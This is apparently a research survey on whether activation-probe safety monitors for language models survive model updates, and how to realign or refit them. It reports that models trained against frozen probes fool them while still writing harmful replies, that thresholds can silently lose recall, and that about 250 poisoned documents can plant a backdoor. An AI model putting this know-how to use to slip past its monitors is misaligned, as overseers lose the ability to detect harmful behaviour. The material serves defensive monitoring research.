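| Held out | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
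|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Duan had set the standard for success at a margin of 0.05 over the lookup table, and the predictors met it in every test except the one with a new model. That exception matters because a developer with a new model is in the same situation. The study included only two models, so the predictors had only one to learn from each time. Most of the predictive power comes from simple facts. In a separate comparison, a predictor given only the model, monitor, update and layer reached 0.67, and adding everything else raised this to 0.70.

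The predictions are still useful for deciding what to test first. When only 30% of cells could be retested, using the predictions to choose them identified up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than using the simpler methods. Duan recommends the predictions for this purpose, but not as a reason to skip testing.

### Probes that survived distillation and instruction tuning

Tsatsos studied larger updates. He trained probes on four base models, then applied them to DeepSeek's distilled version and the original developer's instruction-tuned version of each.

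Tsatsos trained all the probes on XSTest and used a harder test than a random split. He sorted the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe and unsafe prompts with the same alarming words, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth. A probe that learned to treat "kill" as dangerous in one group would gain little from that in another. He also chose the layer using only the training groups.

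| Base model | AUC on base model | Change after distillation | Rotation | Change after instruction tuning | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The results are uncertain because there were only 450 prompts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they are compatible with a loss of about 0.045 after distillation. The agreement across four families is better evidence than any single row.

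The frozen probes kept their old accuracy, but in all eight cases a new probe trained on the successor did better, by 0.006 to 0.033. The classes had become slightly easier to separate in the successors, which hid some of the accuracy lost by using an old probe.

To test whether the safety direction had moved unusually far, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. He made 35 of them by dividing the eight prompt groups into two halves in every possible way. The other three depended on whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. Distillation rotated the safety direction slightly more than all 35 of the half-and-half directions in three families and slightly less in the fourth. It rotated the length direction more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation apparently rotates directions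 in general by 30 to 35 degrees.

The angle also predicted the damage poorly. After distillation, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule predicts. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes do not measure. For the instruction-tuned models, the probes sometimes kept more than the rule predicts and sometimes less.

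Tsatsos then tested the probes on prompts from other sources, mainly on how well they separated 1,319 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that sound dangerous from 655 toxic ones. The AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.042 after distillation and by +0.011 to +0.053 after instruction tuning. Fine-tuning therefore again did little harm to the probes, but their AUC beforehand was only 0.67 to 0.84.

These results do not cover reinforcement learning. Tsatsos tried some models trained that way in a preliminary run, but their activations were almost identical to the base models' (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998), so the run could not test whether probes withstand a change in activations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed Olmo-3-7B through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using a probe that read which task the prompt had assigned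 to which item. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 71%, while a probe retrained at each stage fell to 79%. About half of the loss therefore came from using an old probe, and retraining could not recover the rest. The probed property is unrelated to safety, but the result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning is harmless to monitors.

### Why the two studies seem to conflict

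Both researchers used XSTest with the same safe and unsafe labels, so the closest comparison is between Tsatsos's probes and Duan's refusal-compliance monitor. That was Duan's most stable monitor, with a median change of −0.005 and big drops in 8% to 12% of fine-tuning cells. None of Tsatsos's eight transfers showed a big drop, but if each had an independent 10% chance of one, there would still be a 43% chance of seeing none. The studies are therefore compatible on XSTest, and the contradiction arises mainly from comparing Tsatsos's one monitor with Duan's average over four.

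What they leave open is whether Duan's other monitors would also have survived Tsatsos's updates. The studies differ in too many ways to tell.

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Harm, privacy, stakes, XSTest labels | XSTest labels |
| Starting models | Instruction-tuned, 2 and 7 billion parameters | Base models, 7 to 32 billion parameters |
| Updates | Quantization, LoRA, QLoRA | Distillation, instruction tuning |
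| Prompt format | Chat format | Raw text |
| Token position | Final token | Average of the last eight |
| Layer | All of six fixed layers | Best layer on the training prompts |

The property being monitored clearly matters, since the rate of big drops varied sevenfold across properties in Duan's study. Du and colleagues' truthfulness probes, which transferred well from base to instruction-tuned models, fit the same pattern.

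The size of the update is a less promising explanation, because the probes degraded less after distillation on 800,000 samples than after training a small adapter, which is a much lighter intervention.

How the probe reads the activations is a stronger candidate, and Shire and Kim's results point towards it. Half of their 18 main comparisons used prompts from WildGuardMix, the source of Duan's harmfulness monitor, and covered updates to models that were mostly already instruction-tuned. Duan's monitor had a big drop in 36% of cells, but none of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons came close to one. They also trained nine LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B, with the same rank as Duan's, and none produced a big drop at the chosen layer when averaged over five probes.

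Unlike Duan's, their probes averaged over all the tokens of the prompt or user message, used the layer that had worked best on the original model, and had a stronger penalty on large weights. At other layers the AUC fell by up to 0.106, and by up to 0.157 with the weaker penalty that is standard in common software. A developer can control all three choices, so it would be useful to know which of them keeps a probe working. Token position is a plausible candidate, because fine-tuning trains the model's replies and the final token of a chat prompt comes just before the reply. The activations there may therefore change more than those earlier in the prompt.

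Neither of the two main studies varied the token position alone or tested a privacy probe on a distilled model. Until someone runs these tests, Tsatsos's result is good evidence about harmful-request probes on similar models but weak evidence about other monitors.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

All the results so far concern ranking. A worked example shows how much recall a monitor can lose at its old threshold when an update shifts the scores without reordering them.

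Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful prompts. The AUC is Φ(3/√2), or 0.98. To flag 1% of harmless prompts, the developer sets the threshold at 2.33. The average harmful prompt scores 0.67 standard deviations above that, so the monitor catches 75% of harmful prompts.

If an update lowers every score by 1, the AUC is still 0.98, but the harmful prompts average 2, which is 0.33 below the threshold, and recall drops to 37%. An update that raises every score by 1 increases recall.

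| Change in every score | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 75% | 1% |
| Down by 1 | 0.98 | 37% | 0.04% |
| Up by 1 | 0.98 | 95% | 9% |

One of the real updates that Shire and Kim measured closely resembles the second row. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the frozen probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. The false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, and the AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973. A developer might have welcomed the drop in false alarms without realising that the monitor now missed most of the harmful prompts.

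Upward shifts were more common. In 10 of the 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled and recall rose. Eight of these 10 were among the nine comparisons that started with base models, and two were among the other nine, most of which started with instruction-tuned models. The prompt format also differed between the groups, so the starting model may not explain the difference.

Tsatsos found the same pattern with the threshold unchanged. His probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones, even though the AUC on OR-Bench fell by at most 0.015 and rose in two model families. The monitor therefore became noticeably worse for users with legitimate questions about medication or explosives.

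Duan's criteria use only AUC, so they would not flag any of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons. Measures of overall activation similarity do not help much either. After the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, one such measure was above 0.99 (1 means identical), but false positives had more than tripled.

The purpose of the training also affects how well calibrated the threshold remains. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, and separately on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate rose to 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times after the safety training. After 100 steps, the figures were 1.4 and 10. At the layer chosen for the probe, both kinds of training moved the average activation almost perpendicular to the probe's weights, but the safety training moved it about 50 times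 as far along the weights as the general training did, which was enough to miscalibrate the threshold. A monitor's threshold therefore seems to need checking most after safety training, which is a common reason for developers to fine-tune a model.

A before-and-after test should also use prompts that resemble real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detectors, points out that developers often set thresholds on curated instruction datasets, which can differ substantially from what people type into a chatbot.

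### Probes may read alarming wording

A probe that still works after fine-tuning is no more useful than it was before, and many probes for harmful requests seem to respond largely to how a prompt is phrased.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other datasets. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were nearly as accurate as the probes on the original datasets, mostly above 95%.

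The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless prompts so that they no longer resembled the harmful originals, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of those tested as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time, so they contained the relevant information that the probes did not use.

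This is partly a problem of training data. If all the harmful examples are phrased one way and all the harmless ones another, a probe can separate them by phrasing without learning anything about harm. On XSTest, which removes much of that shortcut, Tsatsos's probes beat his text-only classifier in all eight groups for all four base models, though their lead was mostly smaller on OR-Bench. A comparison with a text-only classifier on an unfamiliar dataset is easy to run, and a high AUC is hard to interpret without it.

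Wang and colleagues trained separate probes on base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. Both kinds of probe caught only a third to a half of the harmful prompts from an unfamiliar dataset, so fine-tuning did not fix their poor generalization.

Relying on a prompt's wording might even help a frozen probe keep working after fine-tuning, because any fine-tuned version of the model must still represent those words to answer the prompt. Duan's results give reason to doubt this, since the privacy monitor detects concrete details in the text and was the least stable of the four monitors. No one has yet tested whether probes that depend more on wording last longer.

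### Score changes without any update

A model's activations for the same input can vary slightly even if its weights stay the same. This happens because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. On graphics processors, this order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. Number formats with fewer digits round more coarsely.

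In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to classify the sentiment of film reviews or detect spam, then varied the batch size and number format to measure the effect of rounding. For probes that read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. Accuracy never moved by more than half a percentage point, and the ranking was practically unchanged. Rounding is therefore far too small an effect to explain the losses Duan found after fine-tuning.

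The effect is larger for monitors that read generated text, because a tiny difference can change one word and the rest of the reply then diverges. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size gave a different token at position 20 in 25% of cases. Across all the settings Khatri compared, 2.8% of the probes' verdicts at that position changed. The rate was 0.15% where the text had stayed the same and 12.9% where it had diverged. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of about 202,000 verdicts.

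About as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other, so overall accuracy did not reflect most of the changes. Sentiment and spam detection are easy tasks, and Khatri expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive to fine-tuning.

Updating a model changes its replies far more than rounding does. If a monitor scores replies, and the old and new models each write their own, a developer cannot tell whether a score changed because of the activations or the text. Running both models on the same saved replies keeps the text fixed, so any change in score comes from the activations.

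## Refitting and realigning a monitor as the model changes

If a monitor deteriorates after a model update, the developer can repair it in three ways. The easiest is to keep the probe and choose a new threshold, which is enough if the update shifted the scores without reordering them. If the update also made the ranking worse, the developer can realign the activations by mapping them from the updated model's coordinates back into the old model's, so that the frozen probe works on them. The developer can also refit the monitor by training a new probe on the updated model's activations.

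| Repair | What the developer needs | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Scores for ordinary harmless prompts | A shift in the scores |
| Realignment | Both versions of the model and unlabelled prompts | Shifts, rotations and other linear changes |
| Refitting | The updated model and labelled examples | Any change that leaves the property readable |

None of these helps after erasure, so it is useful to know early on whether the property is still there.

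### Refitting as a test for erasure

As explained earlier, a new probe that works on the updated model shows that the property has not been erased. A convenient measure is the share of the lost AUC that the new probe regains:

recovery = (new probe's AUC − frozen probe's AUC) / (original AUC − frozen probe's AUC)

If an update lowers a probe's AUC from 0.95 to 0.85 and a new probe reaches 0.948, the new probe has recovered 0.98 of the lost AUC, about the same as Duan's median of 0.981. A median that high rules out widespread erasure in the cells tested, but recovery could have been much lower in a few of them.

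The new probe's AUC must be measured on prompts outside its training set. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can perfectly separate a few hundred training examples even when their labels are random, so a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that the model still represents the property.

Refitting takes less work when the labels describe prompts than when they describe the model's own replies. A harmful prompt is harmful whichever model receives it, so a developer can keep one labelled set of prompts and run it through every new version. Labels for replies, such as "toxic" or "deceptive", go out of date because the updated model writes different replies. The developer must then either label new replies or train the probe on saved ones, which may not resemble what the updated model writes.

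### Realignment step by step

Realignment avoids the need for labels by using the old model as a reference:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models, and record both activations at the layer and token position that the probe uses.
2. Find the map that best turns each updated activation into the old activation for the same prompt. The usual choice is an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix A and adds a vector c, so that x_old ≈ A·x_new + c.
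3. In deployment, run only the updated model, apply the map to its activations and give the result to the frozen probe.

Take the 90-degree rotation from the two-number example, which moved the harmful average from (4, 6) to (0.5, 5.5) and the harmless one from (1, 2) to (4.5, 2.5), so that the frozen probe scored both at 0. The map that undoes the rotation is

x_old = (second number − 1.5, 6.5 − first number)

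It sends (0.5, 5.5) back to (4, 6) and (4.5, 2.5) back to (1, 2), so the frozen probe again gives 12.5 and −12.5.

Combining the map and the probe gives

score = w·(A·x_new + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·x_new + (w·c + b)

The realigned probe is an ordinary linear probe with new weights and a new offset. In the example, the weights are (−4, 3) and the offset is −2. It therefore takes no more compute to run than the original. If the developer fits the map by least squares, the result is also the linear probe that best predicts the old probe's scores from the new activations. Because those scores take the place of labels, the developer doesn't need labeled data, but the realigned probe also inherits the old probe's mistakes.

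Determining an affine map between activations requires at least one more prompt than there are numbers in each activation. If each activation has two numbers, the map has six unknowns and each prompt gives two equations, so three prompts are enough, provided their activations do not lie on one line. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, the minimum is 4,097 prompts. A developer with fewer prompts must simplify the map or penalise large entries in it.

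### Why a simple map might exist

There is a mathematical reason to expect an affine map in one special case. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, considered two models that always produce the same output scores. A language model computes these scores by multiplying its last activation h by a matrix Λ with one row per token in its vocabulary. If two models give the same scores, then

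Λ₁h₁ = Λ₂h₂

The vocabulary is much larger than the activation, so Λ₂ has far more rows than columns. As long as its columns are independent, the equation has a unique solution for h₂:

h₂ = (Λ₂ᵀΛ₂)⁻¹Λ₂ᵀΛ₁h₁

The matrix multiplying h₁ is fixed, so the same map works for every input. If the models also add a constant to each token's score, the map can include a shift, making it affine. Any linear probe on the first model then has an exact counterpart on the second.

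Lee and Kondor prove that models with nearly equal outputs have nearly aligned last-layer activations. The theorem does not cover a developer's usual situation, because fine-tuning changes the outputs and most monitors use earlier layers. Lee and Kondor expect middle layers to follow looser rules, so experiments are needed to tell whether an affine map is good enough there.

### Duan's repair experiment

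Duan tested realignment on 216 cells from three fine-tuning updates, 54 for each of the four monitors. Duan fitted the maps on prompts that did not overlap with the test prompts. Duan also prepared more demanding repairs, such as recalibrating the scores, training with a few labels and refitting completely, to use wherever realignment failed.

The frozen probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair in 105 cells. Realignment repaired the other 111, so the more demanding repairs were unnecessary. The privacy monitor accounted for 51 of the repaired cells, harmfulness for 27, the synthetic high-stakes monitor for 24 and refusal-compliance for 9.

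Two control maps make it unlikely that just any flexible transformation would have repaired the probes. One was a random rotation, which preserves all distances between activations but does not depend on how the update changed them. Duan fitted the other to shuffled pairs, matching the updated activation for one prompt with the old activation for a different prompt. Probes performed considerably worse with either map than with no repair. The benefit therefore comes from matching the two models' activations prompt by prompt.

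The count of 111 repaired cells out of 111 partly reflects a generous definition. Duan counted a cell as repaired if it regained at least half of the lost AUC or ended above 0.70, so a harmfulness probe that started at 0.95 would pass at 0.71. The actual results were much better than that. The privacy monitor's best realigned AUC was between 0.853 and 0.861, depending on the update, compared with 0.855 originally. The harmfulness monitor's was between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. Duan concludes more cautiously that the damage is "sometimes cheaply repairable".

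These tests measured only ranking, but realignment can also make the old threshold wrong. Least squares pulls uncertain predictions towards the average, so realigned scores tend to be less spread out than the originals. The previous section's monitor has scores with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. If the updated activations reproduce these scores with some random error, so that a map fitted on harmless prompts recovers 80% of the variance, the harmful average falls to 2.4 and the standard deviation to 0.89.

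| | AUC | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Realigned, old threshold | 0.97 | 0.5% | 53% |
| Realigned, new threshold | 0.97 | 1% | 64% |

This repair gives the monitor a nearly perfect AUC, but the monitor misses almost half of the harmful prompts at the old threshold and still misses more than a third at a new one. Developers should therefore choose a new threshold as part of realignment.

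### Drift and collapse during continued training

Deployed models change in discrete updates, but a laboratory may also want to monitor a model during training. Experiments on small models in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* suggest that a frozen probe can quickly become useless in that setting. Probes that had matched the model fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training in all three runs. An affine map fitted to about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations restored the original performance in all nine cases tested. Three of these were apparently the outdated probes, and the other six involved moving a probe between models trained from different random starting points.

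The finding that rotation alone recovers about half of the loss comes from a closer analysis of three of these cases. Only one compared the same model before and after further training, and the other two compared separately trained models. Rotation may therefore recover a quite different share after ordinary fine-tuning, where both versions have most of their training in common. But the result shows why a developer should test a more general map before limiting it to rotations.

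Realignment could not have helped with the erasure that the same paper reports. There, training pulled each activation towards an imperfect reconstruction of itself, and whatever the reconstruction left out gradually disappeared. The researcher calls this collapse, to distinguish it from drift.

Information can also fade during ordinary fine-tuning. In another experiment, extra training made it unusually easy to tell from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model, whether certain common words had appeared in the recent text. Fine-tuning then continued without the extra training, and new probes at each checkpoint measured how much of this information was still readable.

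| Further training steps | AUC of new probes | Same probes on a model without the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.77–0.79 |

Because the probes were new each time, neither refitting nor realignment could have prevented this decline. The loss was limited to the signal that the extra training had added, and other words remained about as readable as before. Repeating the extra training at every tenth step kept the AUC at 0.85 to 0.90. Developers who train a model to make a property easier to monitor therefore need to continue that training during later fine-tuning.

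### Probes that do not depend on the coordinates

Instead of repairing a probe after each update, a developer could define it in a way that does not depend on the model's coordinates. One way is to describe a direction by means of example prompts. For instance, the developer could store a set of prompts with weights that add up to zero, run them through whichever version is in use, and add up the weighted activations to get a vector u. The score for a new activation x is then

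score = uᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)

where m is the average activation of ordinary prompts in that version and Σ is their covariance matrix. If an update replaces every activation x with Ax + c, where A is invertible, then u becomes Au, x − m becomes A(x − m), and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ. The A's cancel and every score stays the same.

Leask and Al Moubayed built probes that are invariant to affine changes. They expressed probe directions as weighted sums of as few as ten activations without losing performance on the task. They also report that, in some cases, simple transformations partly explain why probes from a base model do badly on its fine-tuned version. This fits Duan's results, though other kinds of change may also contribute.

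Invariance helps only with affine changes. If fine-tuning makes a feature respond to new kinds of input, as in the feature drift described earlier, the scores for those inputs still change. A direction built from ten prompts may also be sensitive to how fine-tuning affects any one of those prompts.

### When the monitor's score becomes a training signal

The training described so far took no account of the monitor. Developers may also be tempted to use the monitor's score in training, to make the model less harmful or deceptive as measured by its activations. The usual objection is Goodhart's law, which says a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Before training, a high harmfulness score tends to go with harmful replies. Training for a lower score rewards any change that lowers it, including changes that leave the replies just as harmful.

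In the two-number example, if training subtracts (3, 4) from every activation, every score falls by 25. Harmful prompts then average −12.5, the previous average for harmless prompts, and the monitor stops flagging them, even though the model's behaviour might not have changed. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" because a developer who does it may lose the ability to see what the model is doing.

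*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tests whether refitting avoids the problem. The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B, which its developer had never trained to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B that had lost its tendency to refuse. Training rewarded replies whose activations a probe classified as harmless, while a second component kept the model's ordinary answers close to the originals. The researchers froze the probe in some runs and updated it after every change to the model in others.

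With frozen probes, the models soon satisfied the probes completely but still wrote harmful replies, as Goodhart's law predicts. Their harmfulness score on 100 test prompts stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless replies had shifted together across the probe's boundary, much as in the example, and the two groups remained separable. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially while general abilities stayed close to their original level. A plausible reason is that shifting all activations no longer helps once the probe's boundary moves with them, so the easiest remaining way to satisfy the probe is to write something harmless.

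The method probably also made Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest. On 100 prompts that pressured the model to contradict its stated beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Harmfulness fell partly because the models gave irrelevant or garbled replies, though they almost never refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a chicken dish that it called a "bomb". A large share of replies were garbled text, especially from Mistral. These are harmless, but a developer would hardly want to release a model that produces many of them. The honesty training did not have this side effect.

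### Whether a new probe still works after this training

Linear probes trained from scratch on the finished models had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for honesty, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 and 0.99 on the original models. The training had therefore not erased either property, even in the runs with frozen probes.

This is good evidence against erasure, but weaker evidence that the finished models are easy to monitor. The main tests used a fixed set of labelled replies, not harmful replies written by the newly trained models. The new probe also gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in a harmless recipe, which suggests that it relies partly on wording. For honesty, the AUC on the benchmark that showed the improvement in behaviour was only 0.73 in the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training. Because the probe detected lies poorly on this benchmark even before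 training, it can hardly confirm that the model has stopped lying.

The updated probes also ended up at angles of up to 90 degrees to the original ones, but separately trained probes can differ widely even when the model stays the same. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten probes on different samples of the same data from one model and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25, or an angle of about 76 degrees. Much of the difference between the original and updated probes may therefore arise because many directions can separate the groups, and little of it may come from movement of the representation.

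Wehner and Fritz also trained against probes, to make the small model Gemma-3-1B write less toxic replies to online comments. In their first method, the model produced several replies to each comment, a judge picked the least and most toxic, and training made the model prefer the least toxic one. They compared two kinds of judge, an ordinary text classifier and probes. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

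| Judge | Toxic replies after training | AUC of old probes kept out of training | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, using probes as the judge seemed to preserve their accuracy better than leaving them out of training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training favors keeping the differences that the probe detects. They ran each condition only once and describe the results as noisy, so the finding needs replication.

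The new probes did worse than the old ones in every row, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a lot, although refitting should help if anything. This may be because they had too few toxic examples. If they were trained on 500 replies, as the original probes were, a toxicity rate of 11% would have given them only about 55 toxic ones. When a monitor is refitted on a model's own replies, a better-behaved model provides fewer examples of bad behaviour. This shortage does not explain the gap between the classifier and the probes, because the toxicity rates were similar.

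In their second method, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and penalised activations that a frozen probe classified as toxic. The penalty reduced toxic replies only from 38% to 35%. The single probe used as the penalty had an AUC of 0.942, and a new probe reached 0.973. After fine-tuning without a penalty, the training probes had an AUC of 0.974. Wehner and Fritz think the scores mostly fell together without changing order. If so, a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers saw the same kind of shift in their frozen runs.

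Both studies suggest that training against a probe does not necessarily destroy the property it measures. They also show that evaluation should use a different probe from the one used in training. Neither study tested a model that was trying to deceive its monitor, and both used fairly modest amounts of training, so stronger optimisation could still produce worse evasion.

### What refitting involves at a new release

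Outsiders can't easily tell how often laboratories refit their monitors, but the laboratories' publications give an idea of the work involved. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained each design from 100 random starting points, used validation data to pick the best and set the threshold, and tested the result on nine kinds of prompt, including multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks.

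Much of that effort need not be repeated for every release. Choosing among the 100 starting points lowered the error much less than choosing the design did, so a developer could keep the design and train fewer copies. Leaving long prompts out of the training data saves more. Including them made training 22 times as expensive, yet the best of the new designs did almost as well when trained only on short prompts, with a weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 2.4% when long prompts were included.

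If a release has activations of a different length, the frozen probe cannot run, so the developer has to refit it or find a map between the two models. Lee and Kondor show that such maps can work even between model families. They trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B and transferred them to other models without labels. Their map covers only the part of the activation that at least one of the 11 probes uses. The table gives AUCs for five of the probes on the original model, a related model specialised in programming, Mistral-7B and, as a control, a network with random weights.

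| Property | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Mistral-7B | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Harmful content | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Moderation | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

The transferred toxicity and sentiment probes did at least as well as new probes trained on 500 labelled examples. The jailbreak probe lost most of its usefulness on Mistral and a good deal even on the related model. A developer who had checked only the toxicity probe would have missed this.

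The consequences of a failed transfer or an unnoticed shift depend on what happens after the monitor flags an exchange. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system, described in Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a flag from the probe triggers a second check, not a refusal. If an update tripled the share of exchanges that the probe escalates, the second classifier would have three times as many to process, but most users would notice nothing. A downward shift is more dangerous because the second classifier never receives the exchanges that the probe misses.

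Comparing the escalation rate on the same traffic before and after an update is therefore a useful check that requires no labels. A sudden drop is a warning sign, but a stable rate is only weak evidence that the probe still works, because it could be missing more harmful exchanges while escalating more harmless ones.

### What a repair takes for granted

Realignment requires a version of the model on which the probe worked. The developer must still be able to run that version, since the map depends on its activations, and must have good reason to trust the probe's scores on it. Realignment can restore the probe's earlier performance but cannot correct errors the probe already made on that version.

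The prompts used to fit the map must also resemble the inputs that the monitor will receive. If all the fitting prompts in the two-number example had activations on a single line, they would not determine how the map should treat movement off that line, and the map could be badly wrong there. Similarly, in a real model, the activations from cooking and programming questions may barely vary along the directions that distinguish harmful requests. The prompts don't need labels, but some of them probably need to be harmful. Lee and Kondor found that using more unlabelled prompts improved the transfer.

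A developer still needs labels to check the result. With 200 labelled harmful prompts, the developer can estimate a recall of 75% to within about 6 percentage points, which is enough to notice a serious failure. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% or less also requires many more harmless prompts.

A repaired probe covers only the property it covered before. Lee and Kondor tested this by leaving some properties out of a set of eight probes. Only 1.4% of the direction for privacy violations lay within the space that the eight probes covered. With the map limited to that space, a privacy probe had an AUC of 0.68 on both Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral, compared with 0.95 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.93 on Mistral when the map covered the whole activation.

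Lee and Kondor nevertheless prefer the limited map, because a developer who sees low coverage knows there is no good reason to trust the transfer. In their main test, 24% of 21 properties had almost no coverage but transferred well with the full map. They count these as "silent failures". The name is harsh, since these probes did work, but the developer could not have known this without labels. A sensible compromise is to use the full map and run a labelled test on every property with low coverage.

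None of these repairs helps a monitor detect a planted behaviour that no probe was trained to find. If the behaviour was already in the earlier version of the model, the realigned monitor can continue to miss it while passing every test on known properties.

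## What traces poisoned training data leaves inside a model

An internal monitor can detect a planted behaviour only if the behaviour shows up in the activations the monitor reads. Researchers have found clear signs of planted behaviours in many models, sometimes with very simple probes. But they planted those behaviours themselves, and their training methods can leave traces that a real attack might not.

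### What the attacker controls

Three kinds of attacker can plant a behaviour, and they leave the defender in different positions.

- A data contributor controls some of the training data, for example by editing web pages that a developer later collects. The developer chooses the rest of the data and runs the training.
- A fine-tuning customer controls a whole fine-tuning dataset. Some AI companies let customers upload examples and then use a version of the model trained on them. The customer may also choose settings such as the learning rate, but the company runs the training and keeps the original model.
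- A model supplier controls the entire training process and hands over the finished weights. The supplier can also edit the weights directly and check the result against known detectors before releasing it.

A developer defending against a malicious contributor still has the training data and earlier versions of the model, but doesn't know which documents are bad. A company defending against a malicious customer has the full dataset and a trusted original model. Someone who downloads a supplier's model may have only the weights. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders should plan for this last case. Their auditor can read the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison and doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned the model.

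In most experiments, the researchers have as much control as a supplier would, even when they are studying a different attacker. They choose all the data and settings, and they can discard a model in which the backdoor did not work.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%. The finding suggests that a contributor may be able to poison a large model even though the poisoned documents make up a smaller share of its larger training set. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

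"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch with a backdoor that made them produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of that data, the attacker would have had to supply 260 million tokens.

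Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The models behaved normally without the trigger, and their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

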